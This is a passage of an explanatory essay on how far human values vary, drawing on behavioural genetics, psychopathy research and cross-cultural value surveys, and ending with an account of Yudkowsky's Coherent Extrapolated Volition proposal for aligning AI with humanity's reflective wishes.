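Penke, Denissen and Miller expected balancing selection to preserve fairly common variants with noticeable effects, and they cited DRD4, a dopamine receptor gene that earlier studies had linked to novelty seeking. This part of their case has failed, because genome-wide studies have since found that each common variant has a tiny effect on personality. Freese (2018) writes that the overwhelming majority of published discoveries from single-gene studies like those of DRD4 were noise mistaken for signal.

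Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, still favor balancing selection. They argue that most personality traits affect how many children people have, which counts against neutrality, but that selection doesn't consistently favor one level of a trait. This makes balancing selection plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Selection that changes direction from century to century would look much like balancing selection in a modern survey, yet wouldn't necessarily preserve the variation.

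If harmful mutations explained why some people are less trusting than others, low trust might be a kind of malfunction. If balancing selection explained it, trusting and suspicious people would both have minds that work as evolution shaped them. We couldn't infer from either explanation how much trust is morally right, since evolution favors whatever leaves more descendants.

For social attitudes, the data are too weak to choose between the explanations. But the tendency to marry people with similar politics probably increases the genetic variation in them. In the standard model, if the correlation between spouses is r and the trait's heritability is h², many generations of such marriages multiply the genetic variance by

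1 / (1 − r × h²)

compared with random pairing. With the Virginia survey's figures for conservatism, a spouse correlation of 0.65 and a heritability of 0.43, this comes to about 1.39. Political sorting in marriage could thus add 39% to the genetic variance without any new variants, because children more often inherit variants from both parents that push in the same direction. The increase would be smaller if spouses chose each other partly for reasons unrelated to their genes.

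### How fast small differences can build up

*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) is a well-known reply to Yudkowsky's post on psychological unity, based on recent adaptation. It summarizes *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book by the physicist Gregory Cochran and the anthropologist Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accept that humans have probably not had time to develop new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years. But they argue that small genetic changes can spread quickly and have large effects, so different populations probably have slightly different minds.

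Some of the evidence comes from animals. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes from wild ones in 40 years. According to Sotala's summary, border collies learn a new command after about five repetitions, while basset hounds need 80 to 100 and still obey only a quarter of the time. Complex adaptations can also disappear faster than they develop. For example, fish that live in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years.

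The speed of such changes depends on how heritable a trait is and how strongly breeding favors it:

change per generation = h² × S

Here S is how far the parents, weighted by how many children they have, are from the average of their generation. Suppose tameness in foxes has a heritability of 0.35 and the breeder uses foxes that are 1.5 standard deviations tamer than average. The next generation will be about 0.5 standard deviations tamer. In humans, S would be far smaller. But if parents were consistently 0.02 standard deviations less aggressive than average, and aggression were equally heritable, average aggression would fall by 0.7 standard deviations in 100 generations, or about 2,800 years, without anyone needing a new mental mechanism.

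Cochran and Harpending suggest that something like this happened in farming societies, where rulers killed people who broke laws or rebelled. They think the descendants of farmers may therefore be more submissive. One reader replied to Sotala that rulers had more children than their subjects and presumably weren't submissive, so selection might have preserved a mixture. The hypothesis is speculative because nobody has shown that populations differ genetically in submissiveness.

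Dogs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because breeders have controlled their mating far more strictly than any human society has controlled marriage. Even so, when Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs, breed explained only about 9% of the variation in behavior between individual dogs.

Ancient DNA is a more direct test of how fast humans have evolved. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, compared DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 modern people. They looked for variants that became steadily more or less common in a way migration and chance couldn't explain, and found 479 regions of the genome where selection was almost certainly the cause. The typical variant had an advantage or disadvantage of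 about 0.86% per generation. A variant with that advantage would take about 255 generations, or about 7,000 years, to go from a frequency of 10% to 50%.

Cochran and Harpending were therefore right that recent selection has been widespread, but it acted most clearly on the body. Variants under strong selection contributed 5.7 times as much as comparable variants to the heritability of blood, immune and inflammatory traits. The ratio was 1.2 for behavioral traits and 1.0 for psychiatric and neurological ones, and neither was clearly different from an equal contribution.

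Weaker selection on many variants at once does seem to have affected the mind. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for schizophrenia fell by the same amount. The effect on intelligence was spread so widely across the genome that it disappeared only after the researchers removed hundreds of regions from the analysis.

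These shifts are in the scores, not the traits. If a score explained 10% of the variation in a trait, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score would predict a rise of only about 0.23 standard deviations in the trait. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody took intelligence tests or went to school in most of the societies they studied, so selection must have favored something else the same variants affected. For example, the variants overlap with those that reduce diabetes-related traits. In Iceland, selection on the score for years of schooling went in the opposite direction during the past century.

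None of the 12 shifts the team highlighted involves a moral or political trait. The study also covers only one part of the world, so it can't show whether selection made populations psychologically different. Steady selection in one direction caused only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency.

### Differences within and between groups

Later studies largely support the figures that Tooby and Cosmides cite, which put 85% of human genetic variation between members of the same group. In 2008 Jun Li and colleagues compared 650,000 variants in people from 51 populations. About 89% of the variation was within populations, 2% between populations in the same region and 9% between regions. In a 2020 study of 929 complete genomes from around the world, Anders Bergström and colleagues found no variant that everyone in one major region had and everyone elsewhere lacked.

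Sotala's summary correctly points out that small differences in single genes can still add up to a large difference in a trait. Suppose a trait depends equally on 100 genes, each with a version that raises it. In one group, 55% of the copies of each gene are the raising version, and in another, 45% are. Only 1% of the variation in each gene is between the groups. But people have two copies of each gene, so the averages are 110 and 90 raising copies per person, while the standard deviation within each group is only about 7. The averages therefore differ by almost three standard deviations.

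The result depends on one group having more of the trait-raising version of every gene involved. If chance decided which group had more of each, most of the differences would cancel out, and the typical gap between the group averages would be about 0.3 standard deviations. The 85% figure therefore doesn't rule out large average differences in a particular trait, such as skin color, but such differences require selection that pushed many genes in the same direction, or a few genes very strongly.

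Heritability within groups also can't show that such a difference exists, for the same reason as with Lewontin's corn. Comparing polygenic scores between populations doesn't solve the problem, because the scores can reflect ancestry and surroundings as well as the effects of genes. Akbari and colleagues found a highly statistically significant change in the score for height over time when they ignored the history of migration and mixing, but the change disappeared when they took that history into account.

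Tooby and Cosmides allow for small average differences in thresholds. Such differences are plausible, but nobody has established that one exists for any value, or even which direction the difference would be in.

### Psychopathy as a test case

If any common condition involves a different mental design, psychopathy is a good candidate. People with psychopathy feel little empathy or guilt, manipulate others and often act impulsively. Researchers usually measure it with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2 each. The usual cutoff in North America is 30 out of 40. Estimates of how many adults have psychopathy vary with the method, but strict measures typically find about 1%.

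The traits behind psychopathy are quite heritable. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied thousands of pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. Teachers had rated how callous and unemotional the children were. Genetic differences accounted for 67% of the gap between the most callous children and the average child. Antisocial behavior was also much more heritable in children who were callous (81%) than in those who were not (30%). But high heritability doesn't show whether callous children have a different kind of mind or less of something that everyone has.

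If psychopathy were a distinct kind of mind, checklist scores should show signs of two separate groups, as heights do in a crowd of men and women. Grant Harris and colleagues reported evidence of such a group in 1994, mainly in items about antisocial behavior. Larger studies have mostly found a continuum, including one by Jean-Pierre Guay, Hare and two colleagues that analyzed the scores of almost 5,000 offenders.

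Even if concern for others varies only by degree, a small number of people can have almost none. Suppose concern follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5. About 0.13% of people will be below 0.05 if the standard deviation is 0.15, and about 1.2% if it is 0.2. A moderate increase in variation can therefore make extreme callousness nine times as common without creating a new type of person.

Other researchers regard psychopathy as damage to a mechanism. The psychologist James Blair proposed that signs of distress, such as a frightened or sad face, normally inhibit aggression, and that this response fails to develop properly in psychopathy. Brain injuries can have similar effects. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered injuries to the prefrontal cortex before they were 16 months old. Both lied, stole, showed little remorse and reasoned poorly about moral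 problems.

But most people with psychopathy have no known injury, and the evidence that their brains have a characteristic structure is weak. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of the results in brain-structure studies showed no effect, although reviews mostly reported the positive ones.

An experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues also suggests that the mechanism is often present. They showed videos of hands touching or hurting each other to 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men. At first, brain areas that respond to a person's own touch and pain were less active in the offenders. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, which should not happen if the offenders lacked the mechanism. However, the sample was small, and the experiment measured brain activity rather than concern.

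The psychologist Linda Mealey argued in 1995 that some people are genetically disposed to an evolved strategy of cheating, which works as long as most others are honest. If psychopathy is such a strategy, people with it should be healthy in other ways and should have had at least as many children as other people. The evidence is mixed. A 2021 review of 16 studies found that people with psychopathy were no more likely than others to be left-handed, which many researchers treat as a sign of disturbed brain development. In Sweden, convicted criminals have more children on average than other people, but most criminals don't have psychopathy.

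A separate strategy would also need a way to keep its traits together. Tooby and Cosmides say that evidence for such a strategy would be a set of traits that vary together and jointly solve a particular problem. In psychopathy, the emotional traits and the antisocial behavior are only moderately correlated, so many people have one without much of the other. Geneticists have not found a genetic switch or a supergene for psychopathy. A 2022 study of broader antisocial behavior in about 85,000 people found one region of the genome significantly associated with it, and common variants together explained only about 8% of the variation.

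The evidence therefore favors a continuum. Injuries or rare mutations probably explain some individual cases, and callousness may have had advantages while it was rare. If so, balancing selection would have maintained a difference of degree, as in the hawk-dove model, without requiring a second design.

### When a difference of degree acts as a difference in values

Suppose a person will do something that brings him a gain G and causes others a harm H whenever

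G > w × H

where w is the weight he puts on other people's suffering. If w is 0.5, he will give up a gain of 100 to prevent any harm greater than 200. If w is 0.01, he will do so only to prevent a harm greater than 10,000.

Small differences in w change only some decisions. Two people with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 will disagree when the gain is between 40% and 50% of the harm. They will agree that it is wrong to hurt someone badly for a trivial gain and acceptable to cause a trivial harm for a large one. Someone with a weight of 0.01 will disagree with both of them in many more cases, including some that they both find obvious.

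A low enough weight has the same effect as none. Let the smallest gain he cares about be 1 and the greatest harm he could cause be 1,000. If w is below 1/1,000, no harm he could cause will outweigh that gain, so he will act as if he had no concern for others. The cutoff is lower when he could cause more harm, so a weight too small to affect how a man treats his neighbors might still stop him from starting a war.

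The same reasoning shows when better information can settle a disagreement. If two people with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 learn that a policy will cause ten times as much harm as they thought, both are likely to turn against it. Someone with a weight of 0.0001 probably won't change his mind. The offenders in Meffert's experiment responded more strongly to other people's pain when they tried to, so making the victims' suffering more vivid might raise his weight, although he would first need a reason to try.

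## How far values differ when they are measured

How often people clash over what to do depends partly on how much their values vary, whatever causes the variation. Anthropologists who have looked for rules that exist in every society report a great deal of agreement. Psychologists and economists have asked people in dozens of countries what matters most to them, and found agreement on some questions and almost none on others.

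### Universals in the anthropological record

The anthropologist Donald Brown defines human universals as features of culture, society, language, behavior and mind that all known peoples share, as far as anyone has checked (*Human universals, human nature & human culture*, 2004). His 1991 list, *Donald E. Brown's list of human universals*, consists mainly of "surface" universals, meaning behavior and speech that ethnographers have noticed, and leaves out traits that most but not all cultures have. In *Human Universals (1991)*, a 2017 retrospective for Literary Universals, Brown recalls that the list reached a much wider audience when Steven Pinker printed it in *The Blank Slate*.

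The list includes a distinction between right and wrong, a ban on murder, rules of inheritance, ways to redress wrongs and admiration for generosity. It also includes envy and retaliation, so a trait's presence on the list doesn't mean people agree it is good. A trait is included if it is found in every society, even if many people in those societies lack it.

Many of the moral entries also leave the most disputed questions open. Every society forbids murder, but murder means wrongful killing, and societies have disagreed about whether it is wrong to kill an adulterer, a newborn or a convicted criminal. Likewise, two societies can both have rules of inheritance even if one leaves everything to the eldest son and the other divides it equally.

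Facial expressions were once the standard example of a psychological universal. In the late 1960s, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested Fore people in Papua New Guinea who had seen no films and had little contact with outsiders. Each participant heard a short story, such as one about a person whose child had died, and pointed to the face that matched it. Adults chose from three photographs, and most picked the face an American would have picked, though they often confused fear with surprise.

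Some later researchers used other methods and found less agreement. In 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba herders in Namibia to sort photographs of faces into piles according to what the people felt. The piles didn't match the emotions that Ekman considered universal. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but in 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that most of the young Trobriand Islanders they tested saw it as a threat. In 2021, however, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a computer to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, and estimated that regions shared about 70% of the pattern. But the computer had learned its categories from English-speaking raters.

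The evidence indicates that people tend to link some expressions with the same emotions, but not that everyone reads expressions the same way. Even if everyone did, we would learn little about their values, because two people can recognize each other's disgust and still be disgusted by different things.

### Cooperation in 60 societies, then 256

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reports a more direct test, based on the theory of seven moral concerns, such as reciprocity and fairness, that researchers also tested on twins. Curry and his colleagues searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about the matching kinds of cooperative behavior, such as helping relatives, returning favors and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgments, and in 961 of them people considered the behavior good. The one exception came from Chuuk,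 a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

Here, "found everywhere" means that people approved of the behavior nearly every time an ethnographer recorded a judgment about it. The records don't cover all seven kinds of behavior in all 60 societies, and a missing entry could mean that people didn't care or that the ethnographer didn't ask.

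In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies, using a computer to count words related to each concern. They found most of the seven concerns in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between societies that get their food in different ways. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But a word count measures only how often ethnographers wrote about a subject.

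Neither study measured how people rank the seven concerns. A mayor with one job to fill may have to choose between his unemployed nephew and a better-qualified stranger. People in two societies may all approve of helping relatives and of being fair, yet still disagree about whom he should choose.

### A similar ranking in most countries

Surveys based on Schwartz's theory do measure priorities. They sort values into ten types. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared how people in 63 nations rated them. Participants rated each of several dozen specific values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, the average order was:

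1. Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to)
2. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), tied
4. Security
5. Conformity
6. Achievement
7. Hedonism (pleasure)
8. Stimulation (novelty and excitement)
9. Tradition
10. Power

The researchers then compared each nation's ratings with the average of the others. The mean correlation was 0.92, ranging from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. The mean was 0.90 among about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 0.91 among about 19,000 students in 54. If countries had mainly copied their values from their neighbors, their ratings should correlate more strongly with their region's ratings than with the world's. Outside Africa, the regional correlation was only 0.01 higher on average.

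The exceptions were mostly African samples. The correlation with the worldwide average was 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for African students, although the African samples closely resembled one another. Respondents in all the black African samples ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. Answers in some of these samples were less reliable, but the pattern was too consistent to be just noise.

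Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common ranking reflects human nature and the needs of societies. A group needs its members to support one another and to work, but it must also let them satisfy some of their own desires. Benevolence would then come first because families and other close groups depend on it, and power would come last because pursuing it so often harms others. The ranking fits this explanation well, but they developed the explanation after seeing the ranking and describe it as tentative.

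Two groups can differ clearly in their values even when their average ratings are highly correlated. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Students cared more about pleasure and excitement, and teachers more about security and tradition.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Researchers can also split the variance in a value into differences between countries and differences between people in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011) did this in *Whence differences in value priorities?* with three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries and rejected the strong claim that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like part of a shared culture, with enough agreement within countries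 and enough difference between them.

Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used a more intuitive measure. They took answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries to the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981, and calculated how far the answers of any two groups overlapped. If both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width, the overlap is

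2 × Φ(−d / 2)

where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A difference of 0.2 gives an overlap of 92%, a difference of 0.5 gives 80%, and a difference of 0.8 gives 69%. Hanel and colleagues compared groups on 22 measures, including Schwartz's ten values, moral attitudes and trust.

| Groups compared | Average overlap | Lowest overlap | Measure with the lowest overlap |
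|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84% | 6% | Attitudes to sexual and personal behavior |
| Religious denominations | 91% | 66% | Attitudes to violence, mainly domestic |
| Income groups | 96% | 79% | Left–right politics |
| Education levels | 96% | 74% | Attitudes to sexual and personal behavior |
| Age groups | 96% | 65% | Stimulation |
| Women and men | 97% | 90% | Stimulation |

The overlap of 6% is between Pakistan and the most permissive countries, the Netherlands and Sweden. People rated how justifiable things such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce are on a scale from 1 to 10, and the median answer was 1.14 in Pakistan and 7.14 in the other two. An overlap this small corresponds to a difference of nearly four standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of all the comparisons between groups were like this one in showing more difference than similarity, and all of those were between countries.

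The average difference in values between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If country averages follow a bell curve, this implies that about 11% of the total variance lies between countries and the rest within them. Similarly, in another dataset of 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, a worker's language group explained 7% to 17% of the variance in values, compared with 3% to 12% of the variance in personality.

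Such figures probably understate the differences between countries, because measurement error counts as variation within them. The World Values Survey measured each of Schwartz's values with a single question. If half of the variance in the answers were error, differences between countries would make up 11 of the remaining 50 parts, or 22% instead of 11%. Cultural differences in how people use rating scales can inflate the figure, though Fischer and Schwartz found that such habits didn't explain their results.

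### Money and runaway cars

People can rate a value as important without giving anything up, so they may answer more honestly when a choice requires a sacrifice. Economic games in small-scale societies had already suggested that fairness varies a good deal, but they involved few people. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population. It measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favors and to punish unfairness.

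The survey asks, for example, how much of a windfall people would give to charity, or whether they would prefer a payment today or a larger one in a year. The choices are hypothetical, but the researchers picked questions that had predicted what people did with real money in earlier experiments. They also adjusted the sums to each country's median income.

Falk and colleagues found that patience was highest in Europe and the English-speaking world. Altruism and similar traits were strong in much of Asia and relatively weak in sub-Saharan Africa. But people varied more within countries than between them. Differences between countries accounted for about 7% of the variance in willingness to punish, 12% in altruism and 14% in patience. These figures are close to the 11% for the World Values Survey, although the questions are very different.

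The Moral Machine is a website that presents dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the visitor must choose who dies. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine features, such as the number of people on each side, their age, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

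When one side was young and the other old, visitors spared the young about 75% of the time, 49 percentage points more often than the old. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed any of the nine preferences on average. For example, both men and women tended to spare women, but women did so more often.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into a Western group, an Eastern group and a Southern group made up largely of Latin American countries. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that the preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern group. It also quotes Edmond Awad as saying that the main preferences were "to some degree universally agreed upon".

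The participants chose to visit an internet game that was first offered in English, so the results don't describe the populations of their countries. The game's format may also have exaggerated some preferences. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed that most people wanted self-driving cars to ignore age and sex when they could also choose to treat both sides equally. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had likewise ruled out any distinction based on age in 2017.

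### Whether national values are moving apart

Many social scientists once expected trade, television and economic growth to make values around the world more alike. Jackson and Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using seven waves of the World Values Survey that covered 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They put the answers to 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how much the country averages differed in each wave.

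Countries' answers moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In the first survey of each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis chose obedience. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Countries' values can diverge even while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. Much of the worldwide divergence comes from rich Western countries changing faster than others, but neighboring countries have become more alike.

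Across all 40 questions, a typical country's distance from the global median grew only slightly, by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 from the first wave to the last. In 33 countries with data from three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the differences did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

Most of the questions on which countries' answers diverged sharply are about particular practices, such as divorce and abortion, so they measure attitudes more than values. Jackson and Medvedev therefore give good evidence that moral attitudes have diverged between countries, but weaker evidence that underlying values have.

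They found that disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others, with no general trend. In the United States, groups of like-minded citizens moved further apart on political issues between 1988 and 2024, mostly from 2008 to 2020. Countries with more internal disagreement also tend to be closer to the global average. India and South Africa look typical partly because opposing views within each country cancel out in the average.

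### Differences between women and men

If differences in design led to different values, women and men should differ in their values. The measured differences are mostly small. In 2005 Shalom Schwartz and Tammy Rubel analyzed data on more than 77,000 people in 70 countries. Men gave more importance to power, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and self-direction, and women to benevolence and universalism. The median difference was 0.15 standard deviations, which means that the distributions for men and women overlap by 94%. The largest difference, for power, was 0.32 standard deviations.

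Even a small average difference can matter at the extremes. If men value power 0.32 standard deviations more than women on average, the two distributions overlap by 87%, but about 4.7% of men and 2.3% of women would score more than two standard deviations above the women's average. Men would be about twice as common as women among the people who care most about power.

Falk and colleagues found that women were on average more altruistic, less patient and less willing to take risks than men. In a follow-up study, Armin Falk and Johannes Hermle put the difference at about 0.11 standard deviations for altruism and 0.17 for risk taking. The gaps were larger in richer countries with more equality between the sexes. This is surprising if the gaps come mainly from unequal treatment, but it doesn't prove that they are genetic, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

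Men and women differ more in their attitudes to casual sex than in most of their values. In a survey of 48 nations that David Schmitt published in 2005, men were more open to casual sex than women in every nation, by about 0.74 standard deviations on average, though men's and women's scores still overlap by about 71%. For most values, a person's country predicts their views better than their sex does, but neither predicts them well.

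### Similar rankings, opposite choices

People agree more about abstract values than about hard choices because they can rate two values highly without deciding between them. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) notes that most actions serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for instance, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

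Imagine two towns whose residents rate the ten values. The average order is the same in both, except that Ashby puts self-direction third and security fourth, while Barton puts security third and self-direction fourth. The usual formula for comparing two rankings of n items, where D is the difference between an item's ranks, gives

1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / 990 = 0.99

so the rankings are almost identical. Then a series of kidnappings leads the police to ask for the power to read private messages. Everyone believes that this would increase security exactly as much as it would reduce self-direction, and no other value is at stake. Going by its average ratings, Ashby should refuse and Barton should agree.

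Large minorities can also disagree with their town's average. Suppose Ashby's average rating is 4.5 for self-direction and 4.4 for security, Barton's averages are the reverse, and the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 within each town. About 54% of people in Ashby would then vote against the police, and about 54% of people in Barton would vote for them. The towns would make opposite decisions, but two people from the same town would disagree almost as often (49.7% of the time) as two people from different towns (50.3%).

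People would disagree much less often about two values that were further apart in the ranking. If people rated benevolence 2.4 points above power on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 95% would put benevolence first, and two people chosen at random would disagree only about 10% of the time. Agreement on the ranking therefore settles many possible conflicts, but people seldom argue about those because the answer seems obvious to nearly everyone.

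Political choices also depend on much more than abstract values. In *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen studied 20,464 people. People's values shared only 8% of their variance with how culturally liberal or traditional their chosen party was, and 4% with its position on economic policy. The rest presumably includes factual beliefs, habit, party loyalty and measurement error.

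The same value can also have different effects in different countries. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) reports that people who care about self-direction, stimulation and pleasure are more likely to consider divorce justifiable, and those who care about tradition and conformity are less likely to. But personal values mattered more in countries whose culture emphasizes autonomy. Where the family or community has more say, people who value independence may not apply that value to marriage.

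### Whether the questions mean the same thing everywhere

Researchers can compare scores between countries only if the questions work in the same way in each. This requirement is called measurement equivalence. In the standard model, a person's answer to a question is

answer = a + b × V + error

Here V is how much she cares about the value, b is how strongly the question reflects it, and a is the answer she would give if V were zero. If b is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as voting. To compare the countries' averages, they also need a to be the same. If people in both countries have an average V of 3 and b is 1, but a is 0 in one and 0.5 in the other, people in the second will appear to care more about the value, even though they care equally.

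In 2008 Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested this on the European Social Survey's value questions in 20 countries. They found that b was similar enough across countries but a was not, so comparing averages across all 20 was unsafe, even within Europe.

The problem may be worse in poorer countries. Strack and Dobewall examined an earlier conclusion that Schwartz's model of how values relate to each other "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies". Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey says, so Strack and Dobewall separated this habit from the values themselves. Schwartz and Bardi also warn that rating abstract words on a nine-point scale does not suit some of the world's population.

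Even a well-translated word can suggest different things in different countries. Hanel, Maio and colleagues found this for "equality" when they questioned people in Brazil, India and the UK. People in two countries with equal scores for helpfulness may therefore expect different things of a helpful person. When people in different countries understand survey questions differently, the scores can hide real differences in values as well as create false ones.

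### The size of the variation

For most of the values and preferences in these surveys, roughly 5% to 15% of the measured variance lies between countries. The true share could be 20% or more once measurement error is removed, or it could be lower if differences in how people understand the questions inflate the measured share. Countries differ far more in their attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

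Two strangers from the same country differ in their values almost as much as two strangers from anywhere in the world. If 11% of the variance lies between countries, they differ about 94% as much (the square root of 0.89). If the true share is 22%, they differ about 88% as much.

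## Whether people would agree after more knowledge and reflection

Surveys record what people care about now, but not whether two people who disagree would still disagree if both knew the relevant facts and had years to think. CEV depends on the answer, because an AI following it would act on the wishes people would share under those conditions.

### From requests to considered wishes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B wouldn't help Fred by handing him box A. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

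An AI following CEV would apply this reasoning to everyone alive. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also assume they had "grown up farther together", since people form their values partly by living and arguing with others. Someone who reflected alone would probably reach different conclusions.

Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is protecting Steve's other victims. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that this belief would grow stronger as he matured. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

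He uses three terms for ways such predictions can be unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, while at a medium distance they would first need a long education. At a long distance, the wish would make no sense to them.

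The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree, few strongly disagree, and the wishes have little spread or muddle. A majority isn't always enough, because a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could block a weak, muddled wish held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them.

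Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, uses pizza to explain how little people need to agree on. Nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them.

Staying neutral on the death penalty is harder. If the AI let each country decide, people who consider executions murder would see it as tolerating murder. If it stopped executions everywhere, people who think murderers deserve to die would object. So CEV can avoid forcing an answer on people, but doing so isn't always neutral.

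### An unfinished proposal

Yudkowsky finished the paper in May 2004 and warned that it would probably be out of date by late June. He later added that it had gone out of date in two days, because he had realized that he was confusing two uses of CEV. It could be a starting point, a way of asking humanity what kind of system it wanted, or a permanent arrangement for people to live under. He now thought the detailed rules about coherence belonged to the second use, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He also said that he might abandon CEV in 2005.

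Yudkowsky went on developing CEV, and he added a note to the Arbital account of it in 2023. An older version of the entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong, a forum he founded, is therefore misleading when it says that he considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. But he doesn't recommend CEV for the first very powerful AI. The Arbital account describes it as an ideal goal for developers who can already reliably give an AI extremely complicated goals, and as far too difficult for a first attempt.

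Yudkowsky's more urgent warnings are about a simpler problem. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he writes that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means that developers can't yet reliably stop a powerful AI from killing everyone, not that they can't match it to exact human values.

### Why wishes might cohere, and what happens if they don't

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives several reasons to expect agreement. People who disagree may have made different guesses about the facts or reasoned badly. They may also be acting on impulses that they would like to lose, or that they wouldn't want the AI to count. He adds that opposing hatreds, such as those between Indians and Pakistanis, tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi, add up.

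All this assumes that people who correct their mistakes will move in roughly the same direction, so it relies on a shared human nature. Yudkowsky thinks the wish to be a better person looks universal across cultures, but he calls his impression worthless as evidence. If 90% of a population despises the same minority, those hatreds will also add up, just as love does, rather than cancel out.

Yudkowsky recognized the danger that only 20% of people might care about fairness after reflection, and that the rest would vote to let anyone create and torture conscious beings. He still refused to build a list of rights into the system, because that would put the programmers' morality above everyone else's. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and be able to reject it but not change it.

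Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to decide whether to accept the result for all of humanity. If the result failed this test, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if it had unchecked power. If the second result also failed, the AI would shut down.

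People's wishes might also fail to cohere at all. The 2004 paper would then let the AI vary how far it extrapolated and try one other order of steps. If that failed, the AI should stop and report that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense. Arbital suggests that such a complete failure would probably mean the programmers had chosen a bad method, since a helper asked for juice by two people can at least avoid bringing them poison.

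### A generic human or every actual person

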